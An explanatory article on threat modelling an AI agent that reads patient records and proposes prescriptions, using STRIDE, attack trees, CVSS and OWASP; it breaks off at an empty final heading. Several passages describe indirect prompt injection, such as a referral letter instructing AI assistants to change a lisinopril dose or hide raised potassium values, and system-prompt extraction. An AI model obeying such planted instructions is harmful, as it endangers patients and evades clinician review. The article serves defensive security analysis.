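# Threat modelling an AI agent that reads and writes patient records

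## How a record-writing agent works and what threat modelling asks of it

Threat modelling means studying a description of a system to find what could go wrong with its security and privacy, preferably before anyone builds or attacks it. Software engineers have practised it since about the end of the 1990s. The US Food and Drug Administration has promoted it for medical devices and funded the *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), a manual by the research company MITRE and the device industry consortium MDIC.

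A newer candidate for threat modelling is the AI agent that works inside a hospital's or clinic's record system. Such an agent reads a patient's chart, sends the contents to the company that runs the language model, and proposes changes for a clinician to approve or reject on screen. A mistake or an attack can expose the patient's history or alter her treatment.

A language model is a program that continues a text one fragment at a time. An agent is software that runs a language model in a loop and lets it call tools, which are functions such as "search laboratory results". When the model's output names a tool, the software runs it. In a clinic, the tools read and write patient records.

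Suppose a doctor asks the agent, in a single request, to read a patient's recent results, raise her lisinopril from 10 mg to 20 mg a day, and draft a message to her about it. Lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, can raise blood potassium and affect the kidneys, so a careful doctor checks the results before raising the dose. The request is routine, but it involves reading private data, changing a prescription and writing to someone outside the clinic.

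### Following one request through the system

The doctor works in a browser connected to the agent service, the program that runs the loop, holds the doctor's permission to use the record system and displays the proposed changes. The agent service sends prompts (the text the model continues) to the model provider, the outside company that runs the model. It requests patient data from the clinical data backend, the server that holds the records, and writes a history of events to a log store. The sixth part is the patients, laboratories and other hospitals whose messages, comments and letters end up in the chart. They are easy to forget because they don't use the agent themselves.

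The backend uses FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard format and web interface for exchanging health records. In FHIR, each item in a record is a resource. A laboratory result is an Observation, a prescription is a MedicationRequest, and a message to a patient is a Communication. A program reads resources with GET web requests and creates them with POST requests.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a working agent of this kind, built to test language models on 100 clinical tasks. Its core is about 300 lines of code and gives the model 14 tools, of which nine search the record, four create resources in it, and one saves files. The example below follows the lisinopril request through such an agent, with a login and an approval step added.

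To connect ChatGPT to the record system of Epic, a large American vendor, each clinician first signs in with her own Epic account, according to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*. The login uses OAuth, a protocol that lets a person authorise one program to use her account on another without handing over her password. The connection then reaches only the charts that she could already open.

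Next the agent service assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the doctor's request and a description of the tools. In Liu and colleagues' agent, these instructions are only a few lines long and tell the model to retrieve patient data before making clinical decisions and to use the create tools to place orders and send messages. The model returns a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments. In this example, the call is a search for the patient's laboratory results.

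The model has no connection to the record system, so the agent service reads the tool call, sends the backend the matching FHIR search under the doctor's permission, and appends the results to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back to the provider. This repeats until the model returns a final answer without a tool call. Liu and colleagues' tasks took an average of 27 tool calls each. Because each prompt contains the whole conversation so far, a potassium value or a psychiatric note that the agent reads at the start leaves the clinic again with each later prompt.

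At some point the model returns a tool call to create a MedicationRequest for this patient for lisinopril, 20 mg, once daily. In the benchmark, the software executes such a call immediately, which does no harm on a test server. In the clinic, the agent service holds the call, shows the doctor the proposed write in an on-screen panel called an approval card, and waits for a decision. The card is part of the agent service, not the model or FHIR, and a programming error in the service could bypass it. If the doctor approves, the agent service sends the POST request, and the backend stores the new prescription and returns a copy. The message to the patient goes through the same steps with its own card.

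The last step is the log entry. Liu and colleagues record every model response, tool call and tool result. A clinic would also want to record the doctor's decision and the exact contents of the card. With such a log, the clinic can later reconstruct how a wrong prescription happened, but the log also duplicates much of the chart.

### What the agent writes

A simplified version of the resource that the agent service sends to the backend looks like this:

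```json
{
  "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
  "status": "active",
  "intent": "order",
  "medicationCodeableConcept": { "text": "lisinopril" },
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/1234" },
  "requester": { "reference": "Practitioner/56" },
  "dosageInstruction": [{
    "text": "Take 20 mg by mouth once daily",
    "doseAndRate": [{ "doseQuantity": { "value": 20, "unit": "mg" } }]
  }],
  "priorPrescription": { "reference": "MedicationRequest/789" }
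}
```

HL7, the body that maintains the FHIR standard, defines this resource on the specification page *Resource MedicationRequest*. The page requires only four of these elements besides the type: the status, intent, medication and subject (the patient). The dosage is optional. A server that checks whether the resource is well formed will accept a prescription for 200 mg as readily as one for 20 mg. It will also accept one with no dose. Catching such an error takes a separate clinical check or a person.

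The "intent" element shows what an approval changes. Its permitted values include "proposal", "plan" and "order". The *Kenya eClaims FHIR Implementation Guide*, a national adaptation of the standard, says that a patient or a device may create a proposal but only a practitioner may create an original order. On that reading, the agent produces a proposal, and the doctor's click turns it into an order with her name in the "requester" element. HL7 describes the requester as the party responsible for activating the request. So the doctor relies on what the card shows her when she takes responsibility for text that the model wrote.

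Raising a dose also takes more than editing a number. The resource above is a new prescription, and "priorPrescription" links it to the 10 mg prescription it replaces. The link does not change the old prescription's status, so a person or program must mark it as stopped, or the chart will list two active prescriptions for the same drug. Liu and colleagues' agent has no tool for this, since it can add resources but not amend them.

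### Which products of 2026 write to the record

Products on the market are similar to this agent but not identical. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT's connection to Epic in *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), with seven American health organisations as launch partners. Clinicians can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit or which results to review before an appointment. The connection is read-only. OpenAI states on its help page that it cannot currently update records, place orders or message patients.

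Epic's own assistant, Art, goes further and drafts both orders and messages. Epic's *Real results right now* describes Chart with Art, a feature launched in February that listens to the visit, drafts the clinician's note and "queues up orders based on the conversation". In September Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, announced that its clinicians use Art to draft explanations of test results for patients, then review and edit the drafts. Together these features cover both writes in the lisinopril task, each as a draft that waits for a clinician.

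Other products read records on the patient's behalf. TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026) lists three launched in January: OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare (which also has tools for clinicians) and Amazon One Medical's Health AI. Epic is preparing for more agents, and in March it previewed a product for building and orchestrating them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents*. TechTarget reports that future versions of Epic's billing assistant, Penny, are meant to complete coding sessions and insurance appeals independently, so some of its work may no longer be reviewed.

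*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical AI systems by how much they do on their own. Level 0 tools only inform, level 1 tools restructure records, level 2 tools recommend, and level 3 agents act under supervision. The paper's example of level 3 is an agent that assembles prior results, drafts an order and queues it for sign-off, which is nearly the lisinopril task. OpenAI's read-only connection belongs at a lower level. Ye and colleagues also point out that each level inherits the unsolved problems of the levels below it, so an agent that writes can still misread or leak a chart.

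### Why the model cannot keep instructions apart from data

The model receives all its input for the lisinopril task as one text, which includes the developer's standing instructions, the doctor's request, the laboratory values and any sentences that a patient or another hospital has put into the chart. The agent service labels the pieces, for instance by marking search results as tool output, but the labels are part of the same text. The model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens so far, so a sentence in a referral letter can shift that prediction just as a sentence from the doctor can.

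Prompt injection is text that a model treats as an instruction even though its source has no authority to give one. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in data that the agent retrieves. For example, a referral letter might contain a line below the signature telling AI assistants to set the patient's lisinopril to 40 mg. Indirect injection is the main concern in a clinic because most people whose words enter a chart have no access to the agent itself.

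Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older weakness that programmers can reliably prevent. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the contents of the form separately, so that the database cannot interpret the contents as a command. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why this remedy does not work for prompt injection. Databases are designed to handle commands and data differently, and parameterised queries enforce that difference, but language models have no such difference to enforce. Developers can mark the retrieved data, run a detector over it or train the model to give priority to instructions. David C regards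 these measures as ways of making prompt injection less likely, and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent it. That is a judgement about how current models work, not a proof, but a clinic would be unwise to plan on it being wrong.

David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its rights on their behalf. The agent service is at risk of this because it has the doctor's permission to read and prescribe, but processes text from people who have neither permission. He therefore relies on ordinary software to limit what the agent can do, whatever the model returns.

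One rule he recommends, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This is quite workable in an email assistant but awkward in a clinic, where nearly every chart contains text from patients, laboratories and other hospitals. An agent that followed the rule strictly would lose the right to propose a prescription as soon as it had read the chart, which is the first thing the doctor asked it to do. The usual workaround is an approval card, which lets the agent keep proposing prescriptions while a person with the right to prescribe makes the decision.

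### The four questions

Threat modelling is a way to judge whether that arrangement is good enough. Most practitioners organise it around four questions by the security consultant Adam Shostack. The team asks "What are we working on?", then what can go wrong, how it will respond, and whether it did a good job. In *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) defends the exact wording. People often change the first question to "What are we building?", and he objects that this invites a team to reopen the whole system when it should examine the part it is changing now. His advice suits a clinic that is adding an agent to an existing record system. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by a group of practitioners that includes Shostack, softens the last question to "Did we do a good enough job?"

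A team usually answers the first question with a data-flow diagram. The notation that MITRE and MDIC recommend has five symbols, for external entities (anything outside the team's control), processes (running code), data stores, data flows and trust boundaries. Without its boundaries, the diagram for the lisinopril agent is small:

```
outside parties ---> clinical data backend <---> agent service <---> model provider

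^        |

v        v

browser  log store
```

A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parties that do not trust each other equally. It is an assumption the team makes about the system rather than a physical part of it. MITRE and MDIC suggest drawing one wherever a control such as a login already exists, and wherever data passes to or from someone else's system. By that standard, most of the arrows in this diagram cross a trust boundary.

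Another known limitation of the diagram is that it does not show the order of events, such as the requirement that the doctor approve a write before it happens. A step-by-step account does show this, but MITRE and MDIC warn that such accounts tend to capture what the designers intend, and an attacker has no reason to follow the intended order.

Many teams answer the second question with STRIDE, a checklist named after the initials of six kinds of threat. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines each in a line, and each has a counterpart in the clinic.

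| Threat | Meaning | Example from the lisinopril task |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | A colleague uses the doctor's unlocked browser, and the dose change reaches the backend under the doctor's name |
| Tampering | Changing data without authority | Someone alters the potassium result in the chart, so that a higher dose looks safe |
| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | The doctor denies having approved 20 mg, and the log store holds no copy of the card |
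| Information disclosure | Leaking data to people with no right to it | An engineer tracing a fault in the log store reads the patient's chart in the saved prompts |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | A flood of requests takes the backend offline, and the clinic cannot see current prescriptions |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights that one should not have | A patient, who may send messages but not prescribe, writes one that leads the agent to propose a prescription |

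Prompt injection has no row of its own. The patient's message in the last row could equally count as tampering with the prompt, and it would also be information disclosure if it caused the agent to send her neighbour's results somewhere. MITRE and MDIC advise teams to pick a category that is good enough and keep looking for threats rather than argue at length over the label.

MITRE and MDIC also offer a shortcut, a grid that lists the threats that usually affect each symbol in the diagram. It assigns all six threats to processes but only spoofing and repudiation to external entities, because a team seldom knows how someone else's system works inside. Applied literally, the grid would work badly for this agent, because the model provider is an external entity. A team that filled in the grid and stopped would never ask what happens to the prompts the provider stores, or what happens when the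 model follows an instruction in a letter. The grid covers some of this elsewhere, since it assigns disclosure to the data flow that carries the prompts and all six threats to the agent service that acts on the model's output. MITRE and MDIC call the grid a helpful tool and not a hard rule.

The third question has four kinds of answer: eliminate a risk, mitigate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. A clinic that removes the write tools, leaving something like OpenAI's read-only connection, eliminates the risk that the agent will write a wrong prescription. If the clinic instead keeps the tools and uses an approval card, it only mitigates that risk.

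Teams can easily overestimate how much the card mitigates. To guard against this, MITRE and MDIC advise listing what can go wrong as if the existing controls were absent, then considering how each control might fail. In the lisinopril task, the list therefore includes a wrong dose, even though no order exists until the doctor clicks. It also includes the ways this check could fail: she might approve without reading, the card might omit the detail that is wrong, or the agent service might send the write without waiting for her.

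## A worked threat model with its assets, boundaries and ranking

Neha Nagaraja and Hayretdin Bahsi, security researchers at Northern Arizona University, have published three studies of a medical assistant that resembles the lisinopril agent. They diagram the system and list threats to it, then link the threats into chains of attack and estimate how much various defences would help. A clinic can reuse much of this work, but some of its assumptions do not fit an agent that writes prescriptions.

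### A diagram with eight boundaries

*Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2025) adapts the design of openCHA, an open-source health chatbot. A patient or doctor types a question into a web application. An orchestrator, roughly equivalent to the agent service, plans the work, fetches patient data from a healthcare platform, consults outside tools such as a translator and a medical knowledge base, and prompts the language model. The paper's diagram of the system has five external entities, seven processes, four data stores and 33 data flows. The assistant mostly answers questions, so the study covers writes to the record only in passing.

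The eight trust boundaries surround the users, the healthcare platform, the outside tools, the orchestrator, the language model, the repository that supplies new model versions, the programs that install those versions, and the logs. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat every flow across a boundary as suspect and check each kind of element in the diagram against STRIDE. They assume components inside the same boundary trust each other and generally leave them out of the analysis.

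Unlike a plain STRIDE list, this gives every threat a location. Prompt injection appears twice, in the flow from the user to the web application and at the language model. A filter on incoming text could stop some of it at the first point, and further training of the model could stop some at the second. Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that security staff would build the filter while data scientists would train the model, and that these teams often work independently. If the list had a single entry for "tampering", each team could easily expect the other to deal with prompt injection.

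The clinic cannot copy the analysis unchanged, because Nagaraja and Bahsi run the language model on their own servers and treat it as a process, while in the lisinopril task an outside company runs it. They note that a model run by an outside company would be an external entity, with spoofing and repudiation as the main threats. Following that rule would leave the clinic with the same gap as MITRE and MDIC's grid.

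They also put the patient database inside a trusted boundary. Their examples of indirect prompt injection come from public web sources, emails and an outside knowledge base. But the database can contain a malicious referral letter even if its server is well protected. Data leaving the platform crosses a boundary in their diagram, so a careful team could still find this problem, but none of the examples points to it.

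The third difficulty concerns overreliance, which is when people depend too much on a model's output. Nagaraja and Bahsi rule it out of scope and assume that the outputs are trustworthy. The clinic would have little need for an approval card if it could safely assume the same of the lisinopril agent.

### From separate threats to attack trees

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) argue in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* that lists of threats, including their own, are too abstract to rank. An entry such as "prompt injection" does not specify what the attacker needs beforehand or what happens to the patient afterwards. They therefore start from three possible attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records, and blocking access to those records.

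Each goal has an attack tree, a diagram with the goal at the top and the steps towards it underneath. An attacker needs only one of the steps below an OR node, but all of the steps below an AND node. For example, poisoning a model requires access to the training data, a scheduled retraining and weak filtering of the data.

A small tree of this kind for the lisinopril task might look like this:

```
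The record shows a lisinopril dose that the doctor did not intend
  OR
  |-- the write passes through the agent
  |     AND
  |     |-- the agent proposes the wrong dose
  |     |     OR
  |     |     |-- a letter in the chart contains an instruction
  |     |     |-- malware in the doctor's browser alters her request
  |     |     |-- the model misreads the chart
  |     |-- the approval step fails
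  |           OR
  |           |-- the doctor approves without noticing
  |           |-- a fault in the agent service skips the card
  |-- a thief with the doctor's login writes to the backend directly
```

A STRIDE list could contain most of these lines, but it would not show how they depend on each other. An instruction in a letter can change a dose only if the approval step also fails, whereas the theft in the last line doesn't involve the approval step. A tree can also show that two attacks rely on the same weakness. Nagaraja and Bahsi observe that indirect prompt injection and the poisoning of a medical knowledge base both need unchecked text from third parties, so one control could weaken both attacks.

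They score only the first goal, interference with medical procedures, and split it into four risks. They rate each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication recommendation | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedure | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's data influencing another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

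The likelihood depends on how much clinical knowledge and technical skill the attack requires. When several attacks lead to the same harm, the likelihood score is generally based on the easiest one, which here is usually prompt injection. An attacker needs no medical training to write an instruction to ignore an allergy warning.

A wrong lisinopril dose falls under the second row while it is only a recommendation. Once the system carries out that recommendation, the threat looks more like the third row, where the attacker usually has to defeat the orchestrator as well, perhaps by skipping an approval step. Nagaraja and Bahsi deduct one point of likelihood for that extra work. This modest deduction rests on their own judgement, since they have yet to check the scores with clinicians and security practitioners.

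### What the defences are worth

In a third study, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, add defences to the trees and replace their five-point likelihoods with CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. CVSS calculates how easy a flaw is to exploit as

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors represent how close the attacker must get (AV, attack vector), how special the circumstances must be (AC, attack complexity), what access rights the attacker needs (PR, privileges required) and whether a legitimate user has to do something (UI, user interaction). Conditions that make an attack easier have larger values. Many attacks on language models have no official rating, so Nagaraja and Bahsi use the ratings of similar published vulnerabilities.

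The threat model divides prompt injection into two steps, gaining control of the channel that carries the prompts and then delivering the malicious text. Higher scores mean easier attacks. Of the five ways to gain control, taking over the user's computer is the easiest, at 3.89, and using a stolen key is the hardest, at 2.07. The attacker needs only one, so the first step takes the highest score, 3.89. Delivery also scores 3.89. The attacker must complete both steps, so the whole path is only as easy as the harder one and takes the lower score, which is again 3.89. Adding 3.60 for impact gives 7.49, which rounds to 7.5 out of 10.

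They then recalculate the score with different sets of defences and rate the cost of each on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Defences against prompt injection | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | – |
| Protect the user's computer | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protect all five entry points | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean the input and separate data from instructions | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect all five entry points and require human approval | 5.3 | 2–4 |

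Human approval does not improve the final score when the entry points are already protected. It makes delivery harder, lowering that score from 2.22 to 1.62, but the entry points already score 1.62 and the path's score is the lower of the two. Approval is also the most expensive control, at level 4, because somebody has to keep doing the reviews. Nagaraja and Bahsi still value it as a last resort for actions with serious consequences. Approval would help more as the only defence, where their formula gives a drop from 7.5 to 6.5, though they do not tabulate that case.

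Neither result measures how well reviewers catch mistakes. CVSS records only whether an attack needs some action from a legitimate user, such as clicking a link, so the system gets the same score whether a doctor approves every card within a second or compares each dose with her request.

No measurement supports the opposite view of approval either. In *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) call human review the "final and most critical layer" for actions such as changing a clinical record. One of their examples is a discharge assistant that prepares medication changes and waits for a clinician to approve them. Their opinion article gives no figure for how many bad changes the clinician would stop.

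None of the five entry points covers a patient whose portal message is added to her chart, and this gap matters more to the clinic. The closest is the malicious user, but that person types into the assistant, which this patient never uses. A clinic could therefore protect all five entry points and leave her route open. Goh and colleagues do recognise the route, and warn that someone could embed instructions in imported clinical notes.

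CVSS also separates the threats poorly. Of the 15 branches that Nagaraja and Bahsi tabulate across their three goals, 13 score 7.5. They say that equal scores do not mean equal risks, and use the scores mainly to compare defences. Logs and alerts leave the exploitability score unchanged because they do not make an individual attack harder. But it matters a great deal to a patient on the wrong dose whether somebody notices the next morning or at her next appointment in six months. The clinic's own ranking therefore needs to include how visible a failure is and how easily staff can reverse it.

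### What the clinic has to protect

The three goals in these studies correspond to the correctness, confidentiality and availability of the system. For a writing agent, a more detailed list of assets is useful:

- Confidentiality of charts. The agent needs the potassium result, but a broad search may also return psychiatric notes.
- Correctness of records. This covers both the new 20 mg prescription and the old 10 mg one.
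- Correctness of what the agent tells the clinician. A summary that omits a raised potassium result can lead the doctor to a bad decision while every entry in the record remains accurate.
- Credentials. The agent service holds the doctor's permission to use the record system and a key to the model provider's service.
- System prompt and tool definitions. A person who can edit them can change how the agent behaves for every patient.
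- Audit log. The clinic has to protect it against theft and against anyone who wants to alter the evidence.
- Availability. Doctors who come to rely on the agent lose time when it fails, and an agent that overloads the backend can slow down everyone else's access to charts.
- The clinician's attention. Every approval card uses some of it, and a doctor who has just dismissed twenty trivial cards has less left for the next one.

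Protecting the system prompt against changes is safer than relying on its secrecy. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment on ten models in which a multi-turn attack raised the average rate of successful extraction from 17.7% to 86.2%. They conclude that passwords and patient data do not belong in the system prompt.

Attention belongs on this security list because the clinic relies on it as a control and other people can use it up. An attacker could do so on purpose by provoking a stream of harmless proposals, and a developer could do so without meaning to by adding a card for every minor action.

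### Where trust changes hands

Five trust boundaries cover the lisinopril agent. The control in the last column is the first one to consider, and seldom enough by itself.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Who can reach it | Assets exposed | First control to consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-to-prompt | Results, notes, letters and portal messages enter the model's input | Patients, relatives, laboratories, other hospitals, anyone who can send the clinic a document | What the agent tells the clinician; records; charts; attention | Fetch only the items that the task needs |
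| Agent-to-provider | Prompts go out, with chart text, system prompt and tool definitions; model output comes back | The provider's staff and suppliers, intruders in their systems, a thief with the provider key | Charts; system prompt; provider key; availability | Send less patient data, and agree limits on what the provider keeps |
| Agent-to-backend | Searches and writes under the doctor's permission; records come back | The agent service, and anyone who steals its credentials | Credentials; charts; records; audit log; availability | Use a short-lived permission that covers only this patient and these resource types |
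| Answer-to-screen | Text, links, images and the draft message to the patient | Anyone whose words influence the model's output | What the agent tells the clinician; charts | Show plain text, and do not load links or images automatically |
| Agent-to-reviewer | The proposed write goes to the card; a decision comes back | Anyone who influences the proposal, a person at an unlocked browser, a fault in the agent service | Records; attention; audit log | Build the card from the exact request, and block any write without a matching approval |

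Nagaraja and Bahsi have eight boundaries because their hospital also installs and updates the language model itself, whereas the clinic leaves that work to the model provider. The clinic therefore has a boundary between the agent and the provider, which their design avoids. It also has one for the approval card, which their diagram does not contain. If the clinic stored its logs with an outside company, it would need a sixth boundary.

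Record-to-prompt and agent-to-backend are separate boundaries because they fail differently, even though chart data crosses both on the same journey. A valid login and an encrypted connection protect the agent-to-backend boundary, but they don't affect what a letter in the chart says. A properly authorised search for the lisinopril patient's results can still return text that changes what the agent does next.

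### Who or what could cause harm

A patient with a portal account has the least power of anyone on the list but one of the easiest routes to the agent, because she can write a message that it will later read. Very few patients would try to misuse this, but someone who wants a controlled drug or an earlier appointment has a motive. Relatives with portal access can use the same route. A criminal could also take over a referring practice's email account and send the clinic a forged letter for the agent to read.

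Staff start with more access than outsiders. A colleague may find the doctor's browser unlocked, a curious employee may search for a neighbour's chart, and a developer can edit the system prompt. Nagaraja and Bahsi add a point to the likelihood score of some attacks when an insider carries them out. They describe an insider who edits the orchestrator's configuration to skip the allergy check before treatment. An outsider with a stolen password gains part of the insider's advantage, because they have the same access as the password's owner.

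Suppliers are further from the clinic but can affect more patients. They include the model provider, the record system vendor, and the maintainers of the software libraries inside the agent service. An attacker who compromises one of them may reach many clinics at once, and the clinic may not find out until the supplier does.

The clinic should put accidents on the same list. The model may read 10 mg twice daily as 10 mg once daily, a doctor may have the wrong patient's tab open, or a new version of the model may handle the same prompt differently. A tree that starts from an attacker's goal has no obvious place for these, although Nagaraja and Bahsi count ordinary bugs among the causes of misrouted tasks. In the lisinopril tree, the misread chart sits beside the malicious letter because both lead to the same card and can cause the same harm.

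### Putting the boundaries in order

A clinic cannot fix everything at once, so it needs to rank the fixes. One simple method is to score each boundary from 1 to 3 on four factors and multiply the scores, which gives a result between 1 and 81.

| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Requires a break-in at a well-defended organisation | Requires stolen credentials or a particular weakness in the software | Open to anyone who can send text to the clinic, or needs no attacker |
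| Harm | Inconvenience | Recoverable harm to one patient, or exposure of one chart | Life-threatening harm, or exposure of many charts |
| Invisibility to staff | Staff notice at once | Staff notice if they check | Nothing in the normal course of work reveals it |
| Difficulty of reversal | A few minutes' work | Possible with effort, though some effects may remain | Impossible |

Each score should describe one specific failure. Otherwise a team will tend to combine the reachability of a common, minor failure with the harm of a rare, severe one, and every score will come out near 81. Harm means the damage at the time, because permanence is a separate factor. Nagaraja and Bahsi's impact scale mixes the two by including "recoverable" in the definitions of its lower levels.

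The scores below are provisional.

| Boundary | Failure | Reach | Harm | Invisibility | Reversal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-to-prompt | A sentence in a letter makes the agent omit a raised potassium result | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 54 |
| Agent-to-backend | A thief uses the doctor's permission to download charts | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 36 |
| Answer-to-screen | An image link in the answer carries one patient's results to an outside server | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
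| Agent-to-provider | An intruder copies prompts that the provider has stored | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Agent-to-reviewer | The model proposes 40 mg instead of 20 mg, and the doctor approves it | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 24 |

The record-to-prompt failure starts with a referral letter containing an instruction for AI assistants to omit abnormal potassium values from summaries. Anyone who can get a letter into the chart can attempt this, so reachability is 3. If the model follows the instruction when the doctor asks for recent results, she reads a fluent summary without the potassium value and goes ahead with the higher dose of lisinopril. The drug can raise potassium further, and a very high level can cause a dangerous heart rhythm, so harm is also 3.

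Invisibility scores 3 because the approval card shows 20 mg, exactly what the doctor requested, so nothing on the screen looks wrong. The lisinopril tree would not cover this failure either, because its top line concerns a dose that she did not intend. Reversal scores 2 because staff can lower the dose once somebody sees the original result, but the patient may have come to harm by then. The product is 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54.

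The agent-to-reviewer failure can happen without malicious text. The model mistakenly proposes 40 mg and the doctor clicks approve, so reachability is 3. Harm is 2 because double the intended dose may make the patient dizzy or faint from low blood pressure, but she will usually recover. Invisibility is 2 because the card shows the wrong dose, which the doctor can catch by comparing it with her request. Reversing the change also scores 2 because the clinic has to stop the prescription, call the pharmacy and reach the patient before she takes many tablets. The product is 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24, the lowest of the five.

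That low position depends on doctors looking at the card. Suppose the clinic finds from its logs that doctors approve most cards almost instantly. A wrong figure that nobody reads is effectively hidden, so invisibility rises to 3 and the product to 36, which moves the reviewer boundary from last place to joint second.

A design change can have a larger effect. For a dose change, the agent could fetch only coded items and numbers, such as the potassium value and the current dose, and not the letters. An outsider could then no longer reach the prompt by writing to the clinic. Reachability falls from 3 to 1, which lowers the record-to-prompt score from 54 to 18 and moves it from first place to last. The developers would have to exclude free text strictly, because even a MedicationRequest contains it in its dosage instructions. Without the letters, the agent might also miss that the patient once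 reacted badly to a similar drug.

The same change would affect the answer-to-screen boundary, where the image link also begins with text in the chart. The multiplication treats the boundaries as separate, so the team has to rescore the whole table after any substantial change.

These products are not probabilities, and a score of 54 does not mean that a failure is twice as likely or twice as harmful as one that scores 27. The calculation does not include how often real models follow an instruction in a letter. The scores are also coarse, because four factors with three levels each can produce only 15 different products. Moving one factor from 2 to 3 raises the product by half, so the difference between 24 and 27 is not meaningful.

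Lowering one factor at a time by a point tests how stable the ranking is. With reachability, harm or invisibility at 2, record-to-prompt still scores 36 and shares first place. It falls to 27 only if reversal drops to 1. The case for starting with record-to-prompt is fairly solid, but a second opinion could easily change the order of the other four.

### Checking the list against OWASP

The clinic can check its threat model for the lisinopril agent against two ranked lists of security risks, to see whether it has missed a whole class of threat. Both lists come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. The first is a top ten for applications that use language models, and OWASP (2026) released a new edition of it in August 2026. The second is a top ten for agentic applications, which are systems that plan and act. OWASP developed that list with more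 than 100 experts.

According to SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications*, prompt injection is first on OWASP's list for language models, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a system more permissions or functions than its task requires. These three risks match the record-to-prompt, agent-to-provider and agent-to-backend boundaries quite well. Supply chain risks and unbounded consumption, in which uncontrolled requests run up costs or block other users, also belong mainly with the provider. Hidden context exposure applies to the system prompt. Improper output handling is last on OWASP's list, but it describes the image link at the answer-to-screen boundary, which shares second place in the clinic's ranking.

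The clinic should not simply adopt OWASP's order, which has to serve every kind of application. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that practitioners rank prompt injection first although relatively few recorded incidents involve it. Its ranking therefore reflects how dangerous practitioners think it is more than how often it has been detected.

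The first entry on the agentic list is agent goal hijack, in which malicious content changes what the agent does, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. This risk again arises at the record-to-prompt boundary. Memory and context poisoning would apply if the agent kept notes between tasks, since one bad letter could then affect its work on later patients. Insecure communication between agents does not apply to a single agent.

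The ninth entry, human-agent trust exploitation, covers what Nagaraja and Bahsi ruled out of scope. OWASP (2025) describes it as confident, polished explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions, and says early users of agents have already encountered it. It belongs at the agent-to-reviewer boundary and is a reason for the clinic to examine that last-place score of 24 before relying on it.

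## Instructions hidden in patient records

The clinic ranked the record-to-prompt boundary first, but its score did not include how often a model follows an instruction in a document. Researchers have measured this in several settings and found success rates from zero to 94%. The rates differ partly because of the models and their safeguards. The attacker's aim also matters, because stopping an agent from taking an unusual action is much easier than stopping it from reporting something false.

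### Who writes the chart

The lisinopril patient's chart may hold her portal messages, a cardiologist's letter, another hospital's discharge summary and a laboratory's comments on a result, along with her doctor's notes. Liu and colleagues' agent can search both clinical notes and coded results, so text written by an outsider can enter the prompt of a program that can propose a prescription.

The doctor's login and a well-protected database don't help here, because neither shows who wrote the second page of the cardiologist's letter or whether what that page says is true.

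Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, treat any database that other people can modify as an untrusted source. But in their two medical examples, a chatbot that answers questions from drug leaflets and another that relays patients' symptoms to a doctor, they assume that the stored information is safe. That is reasonable for leaflets, which come from a heavily regulated industry, but a patient's chart is more like an email inbox because other people can add text to it.

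Sorting the notes by author would not solve the problem of hidden instructions, because clinicians copy text into progress notes from earlier notes and other systems (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026, *The Model Knows Better*). A sentence from an outside letter can end up in a note under the name of a clinic doctor who may never have seen it. Instructions can also be hidden in invisible characters, images or metadata, according to *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*.

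### A medical report generator under attack

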